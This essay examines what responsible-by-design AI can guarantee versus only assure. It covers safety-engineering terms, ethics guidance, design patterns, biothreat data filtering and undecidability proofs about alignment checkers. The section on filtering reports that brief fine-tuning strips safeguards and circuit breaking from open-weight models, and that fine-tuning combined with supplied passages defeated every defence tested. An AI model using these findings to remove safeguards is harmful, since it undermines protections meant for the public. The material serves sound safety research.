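# Responsible-by-design AI: what can be guaranteed and what can only be assured

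## What responsible by design, guarantee and assurance mean

Responsible by design is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers include requirements for safety, fairness and accountability from the first design decisions, instead of adding them once the system works. Versions of it now appear in research guidance, software engineering and law. Critics object that it requires developers to promise things nobody can prove. Whether they are right depends on what a developer promises. Most of the vocabulary for describing such promises comes from safety engineering, where people argued over them long before anyone made them about AI.

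The idea comes mainly from privacy by design and from safety engineering, where redesigning a dangerous machine ranks above fencing it off. *Privacy by Design* (2018), a fact sheet from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, sets out seven principles, including that the most private setting should be the default and that engineers should build privacy into a system's architecture rather than add it afterwards. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025), "Responsible AI by Design" means building responsibly from the design phase onward, with self-driving car companies as the model to follow. Lu, Zhu and colleagues, writing as software architects in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022), found ethical principles too high-level for developers to use and research on algorithms too narrow, since it covered only the few principles that can be analysed mathematically. The OECD, an intergovernmental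 economic organisation, also uses "responsible" in its 2026 due diligence guidance to describe enterprises that proactively address the adverse impacts of their AI.

All of this describes when the work happens and who does it. It leaves open what a user may believe about the finished system.

### A guarantee and a class

A guarantee is a claim, backed by proof or by a quantified bound, that a system meets a stated property under stated assumptions. For example, a lift's maker might guarantee that the car cannot leave a floor while the doors are open, provided that the wiring matches the drawings and the door contacts work. A passenger who accepts the proof and the assumptions can rely on that property, but can conclude nothing about the cable or about whether a door might close on her hand. The maker might instead guarantee a bound, such as that the car leaves a floor with its doors open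 less than once in ten million trips. The passenger would then know the maximum failure rate, but the failure could still happen on her trip.

In classification-based assurance, someone sorts the system by its hazards, use or capabilities, and the class determines which measures and evidence the maker must supply. Suppose a regulator puts goods lifts in one class and passenger lifts in a stricter one, which requires a second brake, a yearly inspection and a file of test records. A passenger who reads the certificate on the wall can conclude that somebody judged this to be a passenger lift, that the maker took the required measures, and that an inspector saw the evidence. Even if those measures reduce failures, she can conclude only that the doors are likely to stay shut between floors, and the certificate alone does not establish that the measures work.

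A guarantee is a claim about how the system behaves, whereas a class certificate is a claim about what people did to the system and what they wrote down. The difference is not between certainty and probability, because a guarantee can itself be a rate.

"Classification" here means sorting whole systems by risk, not using a model to label things such as photographs, which is the usual meaning in machine learning.

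The basis for sorting differs by field. Aviation engineers sort flight software into design assurance levels according to how bad its failure would be. Standards writers sort AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it. For driverless cars, an important basis is the operational design domain, the conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) in which a car is designed to operate. Some developers of the most capable AI models use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary.

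People use "assurance" in both a strict and a broad sense. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will do so very rarely, with "rarely" given as a number, such as once in a million demands. Assurance, in this strict sense, is the process of justifying that belief. They welcome recent work on making AI more reliable but deny that it amounts to assurance, because it does not yield a justified bound on failures. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a study of Chinese safety terms, records the broad sense, which covers measuring, evaluating, auditing, certifying and arguing in support of claims about an AI system. A class certificate counts as assurance in the broad sense, but it falls short of the strict one until somebody connects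 the class's measures to a failure rate. When the word appears in a sales brochure or a statute, it is therefore worth checking whether a failure rate supports it.

### Risk that people accept

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft standards, breaks this probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Residual risk is what remains after protective measures are in place. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context.

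In this vocabulary, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It has never meant freedom from all risk. Because the public hears it that way, the guide advises standards writers to avoid the adjective "safe" where possible and name the objective instead, such as "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". Responsible by design therefore borrows most from a discipline that had already stopped promising absolute safety.

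Standards documents differ on what determines the tolerable level of risk. The 2014 guide bases it on "the current values of society". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of a technical report by ISO and IEC on AI in safety functions, bases it on the current state of the art. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the basic machinery standard, also uses society's values but makes legal requirements the minimum. It adds that risk usually becomes tolerable at the point where further feasible measures would no longer reduce it significantly. These criteria can conflict. If the best available chatbot still occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, it meets the state of the art, but the public may still reject the risk.

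To bring risk down to the tolerable level, ISO/IEC prescribe an order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces its risk by changing the product itself.
2. Guards and protective devices.
3. Information for end users.

In the lift, a door motor too weak to crush a hand is inherently safe design. A sensor that reopens the door is a protective device, and a sign that reads "keep hands clear" is information. The measures come in this order because experience shows that those built into the product itself are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions. The maker therefore cannot use a sign in place of a sensor it could have fitted.

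In machinery, a guard is a physical barrier. For AI, the word is used more widely to mean a simpler, better understood component that checks or limits what a less trusted component does. Much of what is called responsible design for AI consists of such guards. The design patterns of Lu and colleagues, for example, include a kill switch and a sandbox, which isolates the AI component from the rest of the system. Engineers may plan these guards from the first day, but they still rank lower in the order above than a change to the AI component that removes the hazard. A buyer can therefore learn from the phrase "by design" when someone thought of a measure, but little about how well it will last.

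### Failures and the case against them

A system fails when it departs from its specified or expected behaviour. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Without one, people can judge failure only against what they expected, and their expectations may differ.

Random failures happen when hardware wears out or breaks, as when a brake spring snaps. Engineers can often estimate how frequently these failures occur, but cannot predict when each one will happen. Systematic failures come from a mistake in design or process, and only a change to the design or process removes them. If a programmer wrote the lift's controller so that a certain sequence of buttons opens the doors too early, every lift with that controller will do it whenever somebody presses the sequence. A second spring protects against the first one breaking, but a second copy of the controller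 does not protect against the programmer's mistake because it contains the same mistake.

As safety functions moved from hardware into software, safety engineers turned their attention from random failures to systematic ones, which AI makes harder to find. According to the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, engineers have robust knowledge of how to avoid systematic failures in conventional software. Functions built with machine learning, by contrast, are "less specification-driven" and depend more on observed data. If the training data leave out an important case, the model is wrong about it, and there may be no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find.

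The usual way to bring the evidence together is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its main claim might be that a lift is acceptably safe for carrying hospital patients. Smaller claims support the main one, such as that the car does not move with its doors open and that the brakes hold a full load. Each of these rests on further claims or on evidence such as inspection records. Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term "assurance case" when the same structure also covers security and other properties.

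A safety case is only as good as its ability to withstand challenge. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* gives an example from cars, in which an attacker gets past the signature check on a wireless software update and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This security breach defeats the original safety claim, but reviewers who looked only for accidental hazards would not have asked about it.

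### Three ways in which a guarantee can be impossible

People who say that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

Logic may rule out any general procedure for establishing the property. Rice's theorem is the classic result of this type for computer programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues for a similar limit on AI agents, which it treats as a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device. It claims that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one.

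The limit, known as undecidability, applies to procedures that must work for every system. A proof about one particular system is still possible, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) rejects the contrary view as a misreading of undecidability. A safety claim ($\Pi_1$) is that a program never does the forbidden thing at any step, so observing a finite number of steps cannot confirm it. A provability claim ($\Sigma_1$) is that a proof exists, so finding one proof confirms it. Such a proof guarantees the safety of the deployed system only if certain conditions hold, including that the proof-checking software is sound and the underlying logical theory is consistent. The response to undecidability is therefore to build restricted kinds of systems for which a proof can exist before deployment.

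A method may exist but take far too long to use in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another $n$ hours without one. To support a claim of no more than one failure in a billion hours, a tester would need roughly $10^9$ failure-free hours, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century. Even a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand, is hard to support because testers must draw their tests at random from realistic use, reproduce the real environment, and judge each result correctly.

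Assurance can reduce the testing needed to support a claim by adding other knowledge about the system. Engineers who have examined a design and have good reason to think it nearly free of faults need far less testing than if they knew nothing else about it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet understand a machine learning system this well, because its inner workings are opaque.

Calculating whether a system is safe can be infeasible, just as testing it can. When Franco and Gershenson put finite limits on an agent's context, values and running time, its safety becomes decidable, meaning that a procedure exists to settle the question. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays feasible as they grow. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines logical and practical obstacles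 in its claim that no universal verifier for highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. A developer can give up one of these properties, for instance by accepting a checker that sometimes returns no answer.

**Specification.** It may be impossible to state the property precisely. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) is voluntary guidance for applicants to the European Union's research programme. One of its requirements, marked "MUST", is that an AI system has no negative effect on "the interests of relevant groups". To prove this, an engineer would first have to know which groups are relevant, which interests count, and what to do when those interests conflict. Even a fair hiring tool helps one applicant at another's expense, so no hiring tool could meet the requirement if it were read literally.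 The problem also arises for simpler tasks. The technical report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of verifying AI. Developers commonly train a model to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every light and posture.

This obstacle seems the hardest of the three to overcome. Faster computers ease the practical problem and a narrower design can avoid the logical one, but neither determines what "unfair" or "harmful" should mean in a given case. Somebody has to choose a narrower property that can be stated precisely, and the guarantee then covers only that property.

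### What a class leaves to decide

A regulator can require a system's maker to put it in the right class and do what that class requires, even though the regulator cannot demand proof that the system will never harm anyone. Much of the appeal of this requirement is that people can meet it. But choosing the class requires some knowledge of what harm the system could do, to whom, and how badly. This is easy for a lift, where it is enough to ask whether people ride in it, but harder for a general-purpose AI model, whose uses are open-ended and whose harms may be new. The usual method is hazard analysis, the search for circumstances that could lead to harm, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede "is not an exact science". It takes skill and experience, and there may be little relevant experience with systems that do new things.

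If a system is put in too low a class, its maker can meet every requirement without addressing the real danger. Being certain that the class is high enough might require the same knowledge whose absence made a guarantee impossible. It is therefore unclear whether sorting systems into classes removes the impossible demand or moves it to the choice of class.

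## Design-stage practice: ethics guidance, design patterns and filtered training data

Suppose a city with 2,000 rent subsidies and 9,000 applicants commissions an AI system to rank the applications by need. Caseworkers then approve applications from the top of the list, so a family ranked too low may lose its home. Nobody can define "need" exactly, so nobody can prove that every ranking is right. Some design practices let the developers promise the city an outcome, meaning that the system will behave in a stated way. Others let them promise a process, meaning that people will take certain steps, or a record that someone can later use to find out what happened.

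### Ethics by design in six phases

Dainow and Brey wrote their guidance for the Horizon Europe research programme at the European Commission's request, although it is not official EU guidance. They divide development into six phases, which a team may repeat or overlap, and list actions for each.

The team first checks the system's objectives against six principles: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. It should also consult the people the system will affect and consider how someone might misuse it. If the objectives are fundamentally incompatible with the principles, the project should stop. For example, a system that ranks applicants by need would probably pass, but one that ranks them by how unlikely they are to appeal a decision would not.

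In the requirements phase, the team checks whether its planned tools and techniques can meet the ethical requirements. Dainow and Brey recommend a risk assessment and a plan that names who will do what. In their example, a system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision in a form people can read. A system that manages appointments needs less transparency because it has less effect on people's lives. The subsidy system is much closer to the loan system, so its developers might choose a simple points formula over a neural network that nobody can interpret.

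This phase also contains a partial answer to the critics of responsible by design. If a team believes a relevant requirement is technically impossible to meet, the importance of that requirement becomes a factor in whether the project gets approval. The guidance is therefore less absolute than its many uses of "MUST" suggest.

High-level design turns the requirements into parts of the system. For the subsidy system, the developers would need to include a notice telling applicants that software is ranking them, a way for caseworkers to override a ranking, and a log that an outside auditor can inspect. Dainow and Brey want developers to treat these features like any other technical requirement, even though they don't help the system rank applicants.

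When the team collects and prepares data, it should assume that the data are "biased, skewed or incomplete until proven otherwise". The city's files show whom caseworkers approved in the past, and those may not be the people who needed help most. People who never applied are missing from the files. The team has to look for such problems, correct them where it can, and document the corrections.

During detailed design and development, the team builds the full system and checks the algorithm for bias. One method is counterfactual evaluation, in which a developer could copy an applicant's file, change only the nationality, and see whether the rank changes. The developers should also record how they trained the system and on what data, and let applicants see and correct the information held about them.

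The last phase is testing and evaluation. Standard software tests are unlikely to cover the ethical requirements, so the team designs its own tests from the project's checklist. The team should treat any unmet ethical requirement as seriously as a bug, and a system that ranks quickly and reliably but doesn't meet these requirements is unfinished. The team also tests whether people understand the output. For example, a caseworker might think the family ranked 40th is much needier than the family ranked 60th when their scores are almost the same.

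The guidance mostly promises a process, and qualifications such as "whenever applicable" and "to a degree matching the type of research being proposed" affect how demanding that process is. The process also produces a record, since for each requirement in the annexed checklist the developer can answer yes, or answer no and explain how the project will mitigate the risk. Dainow and Brey make one prediction about outcomes, that a team applying the method rigorously should find no ethical problems left by the testing phase. They support it by arguing that problems are better prevented early than fixed late, but they do not compare projects that followed the method with projects that did not.

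### Patterns built into the product

Lu and colleagues searched the research literature for design patterns, which are reusable solutions. They described each pattern as a feature that a software architect can build into the finished product, together with its drawbacks. Five of the patterns would suit the subsidy system.

An ethical black box, like an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously records the system's inputs, internal state and decisions, along with the operator's actions and the resulting effects. If a family complains, an investigator could use it to find out that the system read a monthly income as a weekly one. The drawback is that storing the financial details of 9,000 households would put their privacy at risk. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the system's components, with the version, supplier and dependencies of each. If a supplier announces that its document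 scanner misreads handwritten figures, the city can check whether it uses that scanner. Both patterns provide records but don't prevent errors.

The AI mode switcher controls when the AI component runs. Caseworkers can override the AI's suggestions or return the system to its previous state, and a built-in guard restricts the component to risk categories the designers set in advance. For example, the city could decide that software may never rank an application from someone facing eviction within a week. This pattern can support a guarantee about an outcome because the rule is simple enough for engineers to verify in ordinary code. They could guarantee that no file marked "urgent" reaches the ranking model, though this would not cover an urgent file that somebody forgot to mark.

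A continuous ethical validator compares the system's results with the ethical requirements while the system is in use and sends an alert when they diverge. For example, it might compare each month how often the system ranks disabled and non-disabled applicants with similar incomes above the cut-off. The validator provides ongoing checks, but it can only find a problem after some families have received a wrong ranking. Lu and colleagues also question whether it suits every ethical risk.

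Of the design patterns, the ethical sandbox comes closest to a guarantee in the strict sense. It runs the isolated AI component in a self-contained copy of its environment. Designers set an ethical margin, which Lu and colleagues define as the "maximal tolerable probability" of violating the ethical requirements. Designers can also add a watchdog that limits how long the component runs. In Lu and colleagues' example, a car's unverified vision system runs for only ten minutes, on roads designed for autonomous vehicles.

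To use such a margin, the city has to decide what counts as a violation. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, acknowledge that AI systems "cannot be fully specified" and advise developers to make ethical requirements measurable where they sensibly can. Since "the ranking is fair" is too broad to measure, the city might instead require that no more than one eligible applicant in a thousand falls below the cut-off because the system misread a document.

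The city could then run the system in the sandbox for a few months while caseworkers decide as before. Suppose they check $n$ randomly chosen eligible applications by hand and find no violation. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches about 3,000. Checking that many would be a lot of work for a city office, but feasible. The city would then have good statistical grounds to believe that the rate is below its margin, provided that the caseworkers judge each case correctly and next year's applications resemble this year's. Lu and colleagues' description of the pattern does not cover how to choose the margin or how to show that a system stays within it, and without that work the sandbox provides only a supervised trial.

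### Filtering what a model learns

These patterns mostly add features around an AI component. Developers can also change what the component learns, which is closer to removing a hazard than to guarding against it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats before they trained a language model.

O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so anyone can download and alter them. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with the weights can undo this teaching through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on text they choose. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently defeat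 the existing safeguards. They reasoned that dangerous knowledge would be much harder to bring out of a model that had never acquired it.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search looked for terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
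2. A small classifier, which had learned from 198,184 examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged too close to the hazardous topics.

Applying both stages to all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A mixed version was equally strict in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, removing 4.96% of documents there.

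To measure the result, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. A model could score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. A model that guesses would score about 25% on either version.

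| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict filtering throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Strict, with the classifier in the final phase | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. They did better than guessing on multiple choice, which may reflect some remaining knowledge or skill at spotting likely answers. Filtering had little effect on ordinary performance. Strict filtering lowered the general average by about half a point and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that includes some biology, by 1.7 points. The mixed version scored slightly higher on average than the unfiltered model.

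O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text. This took about 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood it more than ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous topics.

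They admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They suggest that finding good text to train on may be harder for an attacker, since the test questions and documents used in the experiment cost more than \$200,000 to create. They also point out that a stronger attack might have worked.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model that can search the web could still use dangerous information it finds there. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person with a search tool could look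 up the same information without the model, so the extra danger may be limited. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as abusive language, perhaps because a model needs no precise facts to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that training on deliberately false biology would strengthen the effect of filtering, but it brought no clear benefit and often increased the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics.

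Of the practices in this section, filtering comes with the clearest claim about an outcome, which is that the model will lack certain knowledge. The evidence consists of measurements under particular attacks, and a guarantee would need a bound that also covers untried attacks. The claim also depends on how dangerous knowledge is defined. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle where the boundary should lie and used an existing test as their target.

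Filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to useful abilities. The effect grew with model size, reaching a 7,000-fold setback in medicine, measured in computing power, in the largest models. The problem of outside information remains, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites it as a limit on what any change to training can guarantee.

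Developers filter training data for different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the model's training text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Such filtering may well protect privacy, but "we filter our training data" in a model's documentation does not by itself mean that the developer removed material about biological weapons.

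### Bringing in outside assessors

O'Brien and colleagues could run their experiment because they had a set of exam questions to use as a proxy for the danger. The city has no comparable test of whether a ranking of need is fair, but it could ask someone independent to examine how the developers worked and what they produced.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for doing this. The assessor identifies people in six roles, from the leaders who ordered the system to the communities it affects, and works out who was responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch. The assessor then interviews these people, collects data, code and documentation, and fills in a "maturity matrix", grading each aspect of the work separately for process and outcome on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".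 The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

The grade resembles the class certificates used in safety engineering, but it sorts systems by how well people built them, not by how much harm they could do. Kim and colleagues meant the matrix to fit any use and gave all its rows equal weight. A tool for labelling office documents is therefore graded on the same rows as a system that decides who gets housing. One expert they interviewed said repeatedly that the framework was too high-level, and several thought field-specific versions would make companies more willing to use it.

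They tried the framework on two real systems. One was a document-labelling tool that a large private firm had already retired. The other, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, much like the subsidy system. They interviewed four people about the labelling tool and seven about the housing tool, and asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion of the framework.

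According to the interviews, managers had pushed for the labelling tool because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted its intended users, and the firm never deployed it. One interviewee described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who would use the system wanted to know how it affected people later on but had no way to find out.

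Kim and colleagues collected no outcome data in either pilot, such as how well the models performed, so they could not fully test the half of the matrix that grades outcomes. They also did not interview anyone who needed housing, and one agency employee doubted that such people would understand the questions. They call their evidence exploratory. Their funders included PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance. For now, the framework provides an outside examination and a record of what the assessor found.

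Getting companies to agree to third-party assurance may be difficult. One expert, a lawyer at a large car maker, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. A city has more leverage because it can make an assessment a condition of the contract.

### Evidence that the practices reduce harm

None of these works measured harm to people. O'Brien and colleagues come closest, since they compared models trained with and without data filtering and could attribute the difference to it. But they measured the models' ability to answer questions about biology, and the test was not designed to show whether a lower score would stop somebody from making a weapon.

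The evidence is much weaker for practices that consist mainly of processes and documents. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Their own pilots show that an assessor can find problems, but both pilots reviewed completed work, and nobody checked whether the organisations later fixed anything. They write that a proper test would be a randomised study over several years, comparing organisations that use the framework with others that continue as before. They also worry that companies may use such assessments for show. The city could still rank the wrong families first after completing the checklist, keeping full logs and getting a good grade.

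Kim and colleagues start from the widely accepted premise that the way people design and govern a system affects how it later behaves. Defenders of these practices can reasonably reply that it would be odd to suspend all such work until a study lasting several years had confirmed that premise. Asking questions early can also save money. If an assessor had asked at the outset who wanted the labelling tool, the firm could have abandoned it before paying to build it. Dainow and Brey also defend documentation, arguing that people cannot contest a decision or get an error corrected without meaningful information about how the system works.

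The defence of documentation is the more convincing of the two because it holds even if documentation prevents nothing. If the system misreads a family's income, a log gives the family a way to prove the mistake and perhaps recover the subsidy. This helps only families who know they can complain, and only if someone at the city has the power to change the ranking. Dainow and Brey recognise a similar problem inside the development team and say that the people responsible for ethics need the authority to enforce their decisions.

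## Why no test can certify every AI, and the design that always halts

There can be no test that a city buying software could run on any AI system to learn whether the system will ever do something unacceptable. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that rules out such a test, however much computing power the tester has.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. It covers whether a program will ever print somebody's bank details, for example, but not whether the program is under 100 lines long, which anyone can check by counting. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, then by the theorem no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether it has that property.

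The theorem builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, applied this result to AI. They call a system aligned if a "judge function" $J(i, o)$ approves every output $o$ that the system gives to an input $i$. Their proof supposes that somebody has a checker that decides alignment for every program, and then uses it to do what Turing proved impossible:

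1. Take any program $M$ and any input $i$, and ask whether $M$ stops on $i$.
2. Write a new program $M'$ that first runs $M$ on $i$ and then gives the user an answer that the judge approves.
3. If $M$ stops, $M'$ goes on to give approved answers, so it is aligned. If $M$ runs forever, $M'$ never answers anyone, which counts as not aligned.
4. Give the code of $M'$ to the checker. A verdict of "aligned" means that $M$ stops, and "not aligned" means that it runs forever.

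Since this would solve the halting problem for every program, the checker cannot exist.

The proof also works if $M'$ does something forbidden after $M$ stops, because $M'$ is then not aligned exactly when $M$ stops. This version avoids the objection some people would make to step 3, that a program that never answers seems harmless. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already used it. Its program runs an arbitrary program and then harms humans, so predicting the harm requires predicting whether the arbitrary program stops.

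Melo and colleagues also describe a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the program's own code, and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker meant to handle every program must give a verdict on this one, and that verdict will be wrong.

### Four steps to a system that always halts

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish afterwards whether an arbitrary system is aligned. The journal version of their work, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), has the same proof and design. Its new title is bolder than the text, where they write that the design makes alignment decidable but that this "is not a solution for the alignment problem". They did not build or test such a system.

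The design starts with a finite set of models and operations that already have a proven property, such as always finishing. For example, an ordinary neural network with a finite number of layers finishes in a fixed time because it consists of additions, multiplications and simple functions that each take a fixed time. Developers can build endlessly many systems from these parts, provided they have also proved that each method of combining them preserves the property.

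The second step is to force the whole system to stop. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces an end-of-text marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers already cut the model off after a fixed number of steps. But an AI agent adds an outer loop around the model, in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and plans again. Without its own limit, this loop could run forever and never give the judge a final output. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or a parameter inside the model that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

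In the third step, the judge function checks each output before anyone uses it. If the judge rejects an output, the fourth step replaces it with one that the judge is known to accept.

Suppose a neural network takes temperature readings in a greenhouse and sets the heater's power from 0% to 100%. The owner wants the heater off at 30 degrees or above, so the judge rejects any setting over 0% at those temperatures, and the substitute output is "off". If the sensor reads 34 degrees and the network outputs 60%, the judge rejects that setting and the heater stays off. Whatever the network has learned, the heater is guaranteed never to run at a reading of 30 degrees or more, provided that the judge's code is correct and the heater responds correctly to the setting.

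The owner could also check the network in advance instead of using the judge. An input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values, so an 8-bit reading has $2^8 = 256$, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Eight such sensors would supply 64 bits, and checking every combination would take about 585 years at a billion checks per second. A text message of 100 characters, at eight bits per character, has about $7 \times 10^{240}$ possible values, too many for any computer to check. The judge avoids this problem because it checks only the outputs the system produces, so its work does not double with every extra bit of input.

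Melo and colleagues mention another shortcut, dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checking each region. They also propose limiting a system to about $2^{80}$ steps, far below the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states of a computer with one megabit of memory. But even $2^{80}$ steps would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

### What the guarantee depends on

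Melo and colleagues write that making halting decidable also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This holds if inputs have a bounded length, but not in general. For any program $T$, we can write a second program that accepts a whole number $n$, runs $T$ for $n$ steps, and then stops. It outputs something forbidden if $T$ has finished by then, and "fine" otherwise. The second program halts on every input, but it is safe for every $n$ exactly when $T$ never halts. A checker that could decide safety for all programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem. If $n$ can have at most $L$ bits, there are only $2^L$ cases, and someone could in principle try each one.

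A fixed limit on the number of steps also solves this, because a program that must stop within a million steps can read only a limited amount of input. So the counter that Melo and colleagues propose is enough, though it would not be enough to promise that the system will stop eventually.

The published version also suggests giving the system a utility function, $U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$, where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a penalty that grows with running time $t$ until it exceeds any possible reward. This seems weaker than a counter because it stops only a system that pursues the utility function. According to the proof, no general checker can determine whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers gave it.

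The judge is a harder problem. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written the intended objective as a function a computer can run, and they admit that defining this function is the main difficulty in practice. The greenhouse needs only one line, but a chatbot's judge would have to recognise every harmful answer, and nobody knows how to specify that.

Developers can train a model to act as the judge, and Melo and colleagues compare their design to Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block potentially harmful outputs. A trained judge may work well, but the design then guarantees only that the classifier has approved every output, and some of those approvals may be wrong. Melo and colleagues also point out that the same construction can produce a provably misaligned system if its judge favors bad outputs.

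A judge that examines outputs one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many outputs. Each setting in the greenhouse might be acceptable, but switching the heater on and off every second could still burn out its fan motor. Melo and colleagues recognise this gap in agents, where the judge may have approved each of the language model's outputs though no one has defined what the whole sequence should achieve.

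The design also needs an approved substitute for every input. "Off" works in the greenhouse except on a winter night, when it could kill the plants. The owner could add a rule that the heater must run below 3 degrees, but the substitute would then depend on the temperature reading. If the sensor fails and the owner can't tell whether the greenhouse is hot or freezing, neither "on" nor "off" is safe. Stopping a car suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash, so safety engineers plan back-up functions separately. A chatbot's refusal can also do harm if the user is asking how to treat someone who has stopped breathing.

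### A checker that can say "not proved"

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly answers yes or no for every program. It allows one that answers only "proved" or "not proved", as long as some safe programs may be labelled "not proved". Users who run only proved programs get a guarantee without anyone having to solve the halting problem. A checker that rejected every program would also meet this standard, so a checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs it accepts.

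The Linux operating system has a checker of this kind. Users can use eBPF to add small programs to the kernel, the core of the system. Before running one, the kernel applies the eBPF verifier, which analyses the code without executing it. According to *Keel* (2026), a paper on checking proofs inside the kernel, the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and terminates on all inputs. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide termination for every program, but the verifier only has to recognise some of the programs that terminate.

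To keep the analysis manageable, the verifier approximates the values a program might use, and these approximations can omit how the values relate to each other. Suppose $x$ is between 0 and 9, and a program sets $y = 9 - x$. The sum $x + y$ is always 9, so the program can safely use it to look up an entry in a table numbered from 0 to 9. But a checker that stores only a separate range for each variable has 0 to 9 for both $x$ and $y$, so it calculates that the sum could reach 18 and rejects the program.

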